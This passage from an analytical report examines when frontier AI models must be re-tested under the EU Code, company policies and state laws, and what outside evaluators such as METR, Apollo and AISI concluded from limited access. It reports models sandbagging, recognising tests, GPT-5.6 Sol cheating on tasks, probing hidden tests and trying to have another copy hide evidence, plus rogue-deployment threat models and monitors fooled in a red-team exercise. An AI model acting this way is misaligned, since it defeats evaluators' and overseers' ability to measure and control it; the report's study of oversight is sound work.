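Providers could partly fill this gap, because they must list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. A provider could write, for example, that its conclusion about hacking no longer holds if anyone completes a certain network attack with a budget of 100 million tokens. A specific condition would make it much harder to keep using an outdated test than a general promise to respond to new evidence would.

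#### Timing

If the provider deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish the assessment and the new report before offering the change on the market. If the update is needed for another reason, such as an incident, the provider should update the report within a reasonable time after learning of the problem.

Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model's abilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

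Suppose a provider submits a report on 1 March and makes several small updates by August. If none of these updates is material on its own, the event-based rule may never apply. But the model has changed, so the six-monthly rule would normally require a new assessment by 1 September. It wouldn't require one if the model were completely unchanged. The provider would still have to update the report earlier if new evidence undermined it.

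### Company policies

Companies also set their own rules for testing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had fixed triggers for testing, but the company has since changed both the timing and what the policy requires. One of the earlier triggers used effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. For example, tripling both computing power and efficiency increases effective compute ninefold.

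| Version of Anthropic's policy | What fell due, and when | Requirement for the quality of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months | Use 1% of compute for elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer before the danger level |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements after training | Match the effort of likely adversaries and informally estimate future improvements |
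| 3.4 (July 2026) | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model | Put significant effort into investigating the case for risk |

The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy replaced specific amounts of elicitation with a more general standard. Anthropic's reason was that methods go out of date and that evaluators couldn't confidently predict how large a buffer should be. That is reasonable, because 1% of compute could be wasteful for one test and too little for another. But an outsider can check a percentage more easily than a claim to have matched an attacker's effort.

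Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a comprehensive rewrite from February 2026, replaced scheduled testing with scheduled reporting. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each Risk Report to cover all publicly deployed models and some internal ones. The report must include evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour, but Anthropic can analyse similar models together, so a new report can rely partly on old tests.

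Between regular reports, Anthropic must analyse a newly released model's risks if it judges the model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. If it judges that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to analyse them. Both rules depend on Anthropic noticing the increase in capability or risk, and a weak test may not reveal it.

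The consequences of a test have changed too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate protections were in place. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and some of its promises to delay depend on competitors. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that flexibility is now the main design principle, and that the change broke promises many people had relied on.

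#### How the triggers compare

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use their own policies to decide when to test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets danger levels for similar risks. The table uses the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

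| Trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | No fixed multiple | No fixed multiple | No fixed multiple |
| Elapsed time | Risk Report every three to six months | Periodic in-depth tests, with no set interval | Regular tests, with no set interval |
| New capabilities | Separate analysis of a significantly more capable model | Tests of new frontier models and of updates with unexpectedly large gains | New assessment if a later version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better |
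| Changed deployment | Internal models enter the reports if their risks significantly exceed those already covered | New review if a significant change, such as allowing fine-tuning, makes the old findings inapplicable | Assessment before a new frontier model's first external release |
| New evidence | Included in the next report | Safeguards reassessed | More frequent tests possible if progress makes the safety buffer inadequate |

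Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, once had more precise triggers. In 2024 it aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its framework also uses alert thresholds, which are meant to warn the company if a model might reach a danger level before the next tests. A longer gap between tests requires a larger safety margin, because an ability has more time to grow.

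OpenAI combines frequent automated tests with less frequent "deep dives", as ailabwatch explains in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The deep dives help check whether the automated tests are still reliable. If a deep dive finds an ability that the automated tests missed, OpenAI has reason to doubt similar results for other models too. The deep dives would protect better against weak tests if the framework specified how often they must happen.

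#### What companies do about weak results

Anthropic's log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 review that found some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Tests in one area were also not designed to establish the required sixfold buffer. Anthropic kept the results, disclosed the problems internally and judged that the tests were unlikely to have missed much. It promised to track such gaps in future.

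That judgement may have been correct, but the policy didn't say which omissions would make a test invalid. The current policy leaves more of that decision to reviewers. When Anthropic uses external reviewers, they must examine whether a Risk Report has enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. Anthropic is required to commission such a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests one. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but doesn't judge the substance of its conclusions.

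Sometimes a company responds to inconclusive tests with a different kind of argument. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said ruling this out was becoming more difficult and subjective. It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 instead of relying on the capability assessment alone.

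OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more explicit about sandbagging. If a model can and does distort its evaluations, the framework lists two possible responses. OpenAI can find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem, or it can use a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored. In either case, OpenAI would not take the result of a completed test at face value, however recent the test. The framework describes these as potential responses in an area of continuing research, so they are weaker than firm requirements.

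OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had.

This precaution is more disruptive at higher thresholds. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must stop developing a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A fuller test is more useful here than at a threshold that only requires an extra filter, because a reliable negative result could avoid a long delay. OpenAI's internal safety group can also request further evaluation before a release, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

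### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

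The law lets large developers define what counts as a substantial modification. They must explain their definition in a published safety framework, review the framework at least once a year and follow it. Violations can lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million each. A developer that promises in its framework to test again after a certain change therefore risks a penalty if it doesn't.

A retesting promise in a company's best-known policy may not be the one that California can enforce. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the California requirement, while its Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also addresses the California law in a separate document and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

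California's law sets no minimum for elicitation, access or testing time, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could break that rule by presenting a brief test as proof that its model is safe, but an honest report of a weak test would not be misleading merely because the test was weak.

New York's RAISE Act, whose duties apply from 1 January 2027, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year. A review may lead a company to improve its tests, but it doesn't necessarily mean repeating the evaluation of any particular model.

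### Do fixed schedules create redundant work?

Companies object that fixed schedules make teams repeat tests when they could be improving the tests. Anthropic found that testing every three months led teams to favour frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods. It finished one round three days late because the extra time allowed better elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

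This objection is serious when skilled staff are scarce, because a team with a quarterly deadline may run four shallow evaluations a year when one deep evaluation would have found more.

The money and time needed to repeat a test depend heavily on the kind of test. AISI's hacking tasks cost about $3,550 a round, so running them every quarter would cost about $14,200 a year, plus staff time. The laboratory trial of novices took more than a year, so the same team couldn't repeat it every quarter. A fixed schedule is therefore much easier to justify for the automated hacking tasks.

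The chairs who led the drafting of the EU's Safety & Security Chapter assumed that its rules would cover about 5 to 15 providers. In their statement accompanying the chapter, they warn that hundreds of models may exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to limit the duties to models at the frontier of capability. Otherwise, many companies could spend time repeatedly assessing models that are far less capable than those already on the market.

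Supporters of fixed dates can reply that event-based rules work only if someone notices the event. Without testing a model, a developer may not know that it has become much more capable. Event-based rules can also miss a series of small gains, none of which would require a separate analysis under Anthropic's current policy. Anthropic can assess the total change in its regular Risk Report.

A date is also easier for outsiders to check. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report within six months, but only the company may know whether it had evidence of a significant increase in capability.

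The EU Code addresses much of the complaint about redundancy by letting providers keep results that are still appropriate and skip the six-monthly update for unchanged models. OpenAI's combination of automated tests and deep dives also saves effort. A sensible arrangement would be to run tests that take little effort on fixed dates and reserve more demanding ones for significant changes or doubtful results. The routine tests would need to meet a minimum standard, since repeating a weak test on time adds little.

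## What have outside evaluators concluded when access or time fell short?

When no law or policy requires a repeat, outside evaluators have to decide how much they can conclude from a short or shallow test. METR has published such decisions since 2024 and has come to rely more on information from the developers alongside its own tests.

### o1 and GPT-4.5

In September 2024, METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview and twelve with the smaller o1-mini, according to miclchen. Neither model did better on autonomy and AI research tasks than the best public model METR had already tested. But METR said it could not confidently set an upper bound on the models' capabilities, because a little work on the harness had raised their scores substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

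US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the institutes now called CAISI and the AI Security Institute, had similar trouble with the full o1 that December and called their joint test a "partial assessment". The early version they received often made mistakes when using tools and formatting output. Staff tested it on practice tasks, fixed the prompts and harness, and ran the full evaluation. They then found more bugs, fixed what they could and ran the whole evaluation again. They still expected users to find more ways to improve its performance. They made no claim about other versions of o1 and said their results did not indicate whether any version was safe to release.

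METR also reached a limited conclusion about GPT-4.5, which it had for a week in February 2025. It received an earlier checkpoint, some of OpenAI's internal results and help in interpreting them. It ran quick experiments with a harness designed for o1 and estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes. Its results placed GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1, as OpenAI's own scores had. This agreement suggests that METR's set-up had no serious fault, since such a fault would probably have produced a different ranking. It wouldn't reveal an error that both organisations made, such as overlooking a better way to prompt the model.

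The GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025) states that outside evaluators can give only limited safety assurances by testing a model after its training has finished. Stronger assurances may require testing during development, testing for sandbagging and accounting for known elicitation gaps. Extra days with the finished GPT-4.5 could have helped with sandbagging and elicitation, but they could not have replaced testing during development.

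The limits of METR's test mattered less for this release than they might have. GPT-4.5 scored below three of OpenAI's earlier systems on most of the company's own evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI rated the risk from the model's autonomy as low. OpenAI also did the follow-up itself, running a final round of automated tests on the launched version.

### GPT-5

METR reached broader conclusions about GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, after working on the model for three weeks. OpenAI gave METR all the key background information it asked for, as well as reasoning traces for some of the tests. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 15 minutes (95% confidence interval 65 minutes to 4.5 hours), compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3.

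According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, METR tentatively judged that the model was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, to sabotage AI development, or to copy itself and operate outside human control. METR also thought the model was unlikely to mislead researchers significantly about its abilities. It expected these conclusions to hold after a further improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5.

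METR could say more about GPT-5 than about o1, partly because it understood GPT-5's failures better. GPT-5 never succeeded on at least seven tasks where METR was confident that the model had reached a real limit. METR had thought most of o1's failures were spurious.

METR used o4-mini to check GPT-5's reasoning traces from 789 runs for sandbagging, and found no clear sign that the model had underperformed on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that automated review of the traces caught many cases of cheating. The lack of visible sandbagging is more reassuring because GPT-5's traces did sometimes reveal misbehaviour. But METR staff found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test and changed its approach to suit it. METR acknowledged that a sufficiently capable model could defeat its checks, though it thought this was probably well beyond current models.

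OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" about matters that METR could not settle from scores and traces.

| Way METR's conclusion could be wrong | OpenAI's assurance |
|---|---|
| Training taught the model to hide its abilities or reasoning | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was a larger advance than it appeared | The abilities METR measured fitted the growth in effective training compute |
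| OpenAI knew something that METR's tests had missed | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance |

These are OpenAI's statements about its own product, and the last row covers only what OpenAI knew. But they are specific enough that a later disclosure could contradict them, which gives OpenAI a reason to be careful. METR said the background information gave it much higher confidence than it had in its previous pre-release tests.

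The test still came late for some risks. METR noted that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed, because the model could cause harm inside OpenAI or after someone stole its weights. The Future of Life Institute, which compared companies' practices partly through surveys of the companies, reports that outsiders finished testing GPT-5 after OpenAI had deployed it widely inside the company. METR partly addressed this problem by allowing for further improvement, so its conclusion also covers a slightly stronger model that OpenAI might already be using. In November 2025, METR tested a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for two weeks.

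The security company Pattern Labs based a firm conclusion about GPT-5's hacking ability on less evidence. With 50 turns per attempt, GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that the model would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help and could not automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets. But a model that could solve half of all hard challenges would fail all four in a random set about 6% of the time. GPT-5 had also made significant progress on hard challenges it did not finish, so the 50-turn limit may have lowered its score. When Irregular later allowed 1,000 turns, newer models kept benefiting from longer runs. A conclusion limited to what GPT-5 could do within 50 turns would have been better supported.

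### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had unusually deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but it could not reliably measure the model's time horizon because the model cheated so often. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version with safeguards turned off, raw reasoning traces, a guide to setting up OpenAI's own Codex harness and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. This access removed several common causes of a misleading result. METR does not state how long the test took.

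METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one case, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

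| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done those tasks honestly |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are a fair sample |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model could have done all those tasks honestly |

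All three assumptions are doubtful. A model may cheat on a task it could have solved, because cheating can be quicker. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the remaining attempts are not a fair sample. The lowest and highest estimates are more useful as rough limits on the true value, but they differ by a factor of more than 20.

METR relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far enough beyond the state of the art to fully automate AI research or reach the Critical threshold.

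The benchmark scores support this conclusion even if the model cheated on those tests too. Cheating would have raised the scores, so if they still looked ordinary, the model's real ability was probably no higher than they suggested. The scores could still have understated its ability if OpenAI used a weak harness or shared only some of its results. METR's post does not list the scores, so readers can't check them.

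The trend is weaker evidence because it describes a typical new model, and evaluators test each model partly to find any that aren't typical. GPT-5's horizon was about 2.25 hours in August 2025. To reach 11.3 hours by late June 2026, horizons would have had to double about every four and a half months, compared with roughly every two months to reach 71 hours and every six or seven weeks to reach 270. The comparison is rough because METR enlarged its task suite in the meantime, but 11.3 hours looks the most like steady progress.

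The strength of METR's reasoning also depends on how far the state of the art was from the threshold. METR had recently found that the best agents inside four leading companies were significantly weaker at strategic judgement than at work whose results are easy to check. A model somewhat better than those agents would probably still be unable to automate all AI research. METR's reasoning is therefore sound for the very high threshold it was considering, but it would be much less convincing for a threshold just above the state of the art, where even a moderate error could change the answer.

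A targeted rerun could have improved the estimate, since METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. METR could have repaired the environments that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited, reworded the instructions and repeated only the affected tasks, but it announced no such rerun in its post. A rerun would probably not have changed the conclusion about the Critical threshold, but it would have given METR a better baseline for the next model.

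OpenAI had detected and shared incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated or concealed what it had done, including attempts to have another copy of the model hide evidence. METR took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. This is only moderate evidence, because monitoring that catches obvious misbehaviour may miss careful concealment. METR recognises this problem and might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

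METR's main conclusion rested partly on scores that OpenAI had shared, and the confidentiality agreement let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information. If those scores were not public, OpenAI could have blocked a less favourable conclusion drawn from them, and readers might never have learned of it. However, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the post only for confidential information.

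### How long evaluators get

METR's three weeks with GPT-5 were long by recent standards. The table gives some of the periods that miclchen collected.

| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days in OpenAI's account, three weeks in METR's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week each |
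| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least two to three days of attacks on the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |

The list includes only tests with a published length, so these tests may not be typical. All were shorter than the 20 business days in the EU code's example.

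AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before release, and checked it for signs of misalignment, such as attempts at self-preservation. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice". According to the Future of Life Institute, outside evaluators sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, which Anthropic tried to reproduce and compared with its own results for the snapshots and the final version. This is a sensible way to follow up a rushed test, because the developer has the final model and more time. But the public then depends largely on the developer's summary of what the evaluators found.

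Some companies reported longer tests to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind gave at least one evaluator between three and five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI gave one more than five weeks with Grok 4. Neither company named its evaluators. Google DeepMind's own experts rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. Tests like these may be useful to the company, but outsiders can't ask the evaluators what they concluded or how confident they were.

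### When an evaluator gives no verdict

Apollo received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that the necessary experiments would take a long time.

*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, attributes the missing verdict to the model's high evaluation awareness and objects that Anthropic treated the matter as a footnote. This explanation is compatible with the one about time, because an evaluator has to design new tests if a model often recognises the usual ones, and Apollo had less than two weeks.

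A missing verdict doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but a developer can't count it as a pass either. A missing verdict matters more when the developer's own evidence is weak. The same critique points out that Anthropic's conclusion about the model's autonomy rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff and qualitative impressions. Apollo was right to withhold a verdict, because its other verdicts would be less credible if it issued them regardless of the evidence.

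METR later reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for the model, and METR's *Featured Research* dates the review to 12 March, five weeks after the release. According to METR (2026), Anthropic claimed, among other things, that its assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. Anthropic listed external testing as part of the evidence, although Apollo had given no formal assessment. A review like METR's can find gaps in the argument but can't replace the experiments that Apollo had no time to develop.

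### The UK institute's access in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first letting AISI test it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing of its models, and that similar US organisations did have access. Anthropic did not confirm its reasons. UK officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access.

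On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had responded to ITPro by the time its article was published. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. As described, the policy delays foreign testing but doesn't ban it, which is consistent with AISI testing GPT-6 Astra before its public release. But if US testing finishes just before a launch, AISI has almost no time to test the model before release.

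Access improved in October. The Indian Express reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, so it remained unclear whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary. Narayan was confident testing would continue, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". By 1 December, AISI had also published results for GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardened cyber range.

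#### Can one government's test replace another's?

The joint test of o1 shows how much two governments' results can differ. The US institute used 40 public hacking challenges, and o1 solved 45% of them at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best other model. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. Of the challenges the UK institute rated at technical non-expert level, o1 solved 79% and the best other model solved 90%. Both solved 46% of those at cybersecurity apprentice level.

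The US result alone would have suggested that o1 was better at hacking than the other models, but the UK result suggested that it was no better and possibly worse. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since o1 led by only four challenges in the US test. The disagreement was still informative because the institutes could compare their results and discuss their methods.

A US test could replace a UK one if it addressed the UK's question and the UK could examine the method and results. If the US shares nothing, the UK knows only that a test took place and that the company released the model afterwards, not what the testers tried, what they found or whether the company acted on the findings.

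Even when governments share their results, a second test can find what the first one missed. Suppose each test has a 70% chance of revealing a dangerous ability and their errors are independent. One test would miss it 30% of the time, but both would miss it only 9% of the time. The real benefit is probably smaller, because two rushed tests may miss the same things.

AISI had Fable 5.1 as a partial substitute for Mythos 5.1, since the two have the same weights. A successful attack by Fable would be evidence about both models, but a failed attack might be due only to Fable's stronger filters.

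### Testing each release or reviewing the company

A review of a whole company can cover models that no outsider would otherwise test for months. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available internally at least six weeks before announcing it.

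METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, was a first attempt at such a review. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. It assessed whether a company's own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission.

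According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and incidents that the companies had reported privately. It also relied on information about the models' architecture to conclude that the most capable model at each company could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. This conclusion, which a tester limited to queries could not have established, gave METR more reason to trust monitoring of the reasoning traces.

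A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and attacked its monitoring software while playing the role of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher's planning notes would have revealed the attack almost immediately if Anthropic had monitored them too. METR concluded that current models, which have to write out their plans, would find such an attack very hard.

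METR says this broad evidence and deep access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR is judging its own work, but its reason is convincing. It could set the limit by combining evidence about the agents' weaknesses with evidence about how the company would detect and stop them, so it did not have to find the most that any model could do.

METR's review covered February and March, so the evidence was about two months old when METR published it. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and the Hugging Face incident followed in July. The review also concerned loss of control, so it can't show whether the filters on a new public model will stop someone from getting help with a weapon. Some of its results are not public. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, says METR also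 prepared a private report for each company.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) suggests matching the kind of outside work to the risk. Confirming selected parts of the developer's assessment may be enough when a model is far from a dangerous threshold. If the model is near or beyond the threshold, outsiders may also need to test it with their own methods. The Forum adds that reviewing how a company designed its tests won't catch errors that appear only when someone runs them.

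METR combined the two approaches for GPT-5.6 Sol by having OpenAI update its answers to the main claims in the Frontier Risk Report questionnaire. Updating an earlier review takes less work than starting over, so evaluators can spend more of a short test on what is new in the model. They still need to run that test, because they could not have learned from a review completed in March how often a model released in June would cheat.
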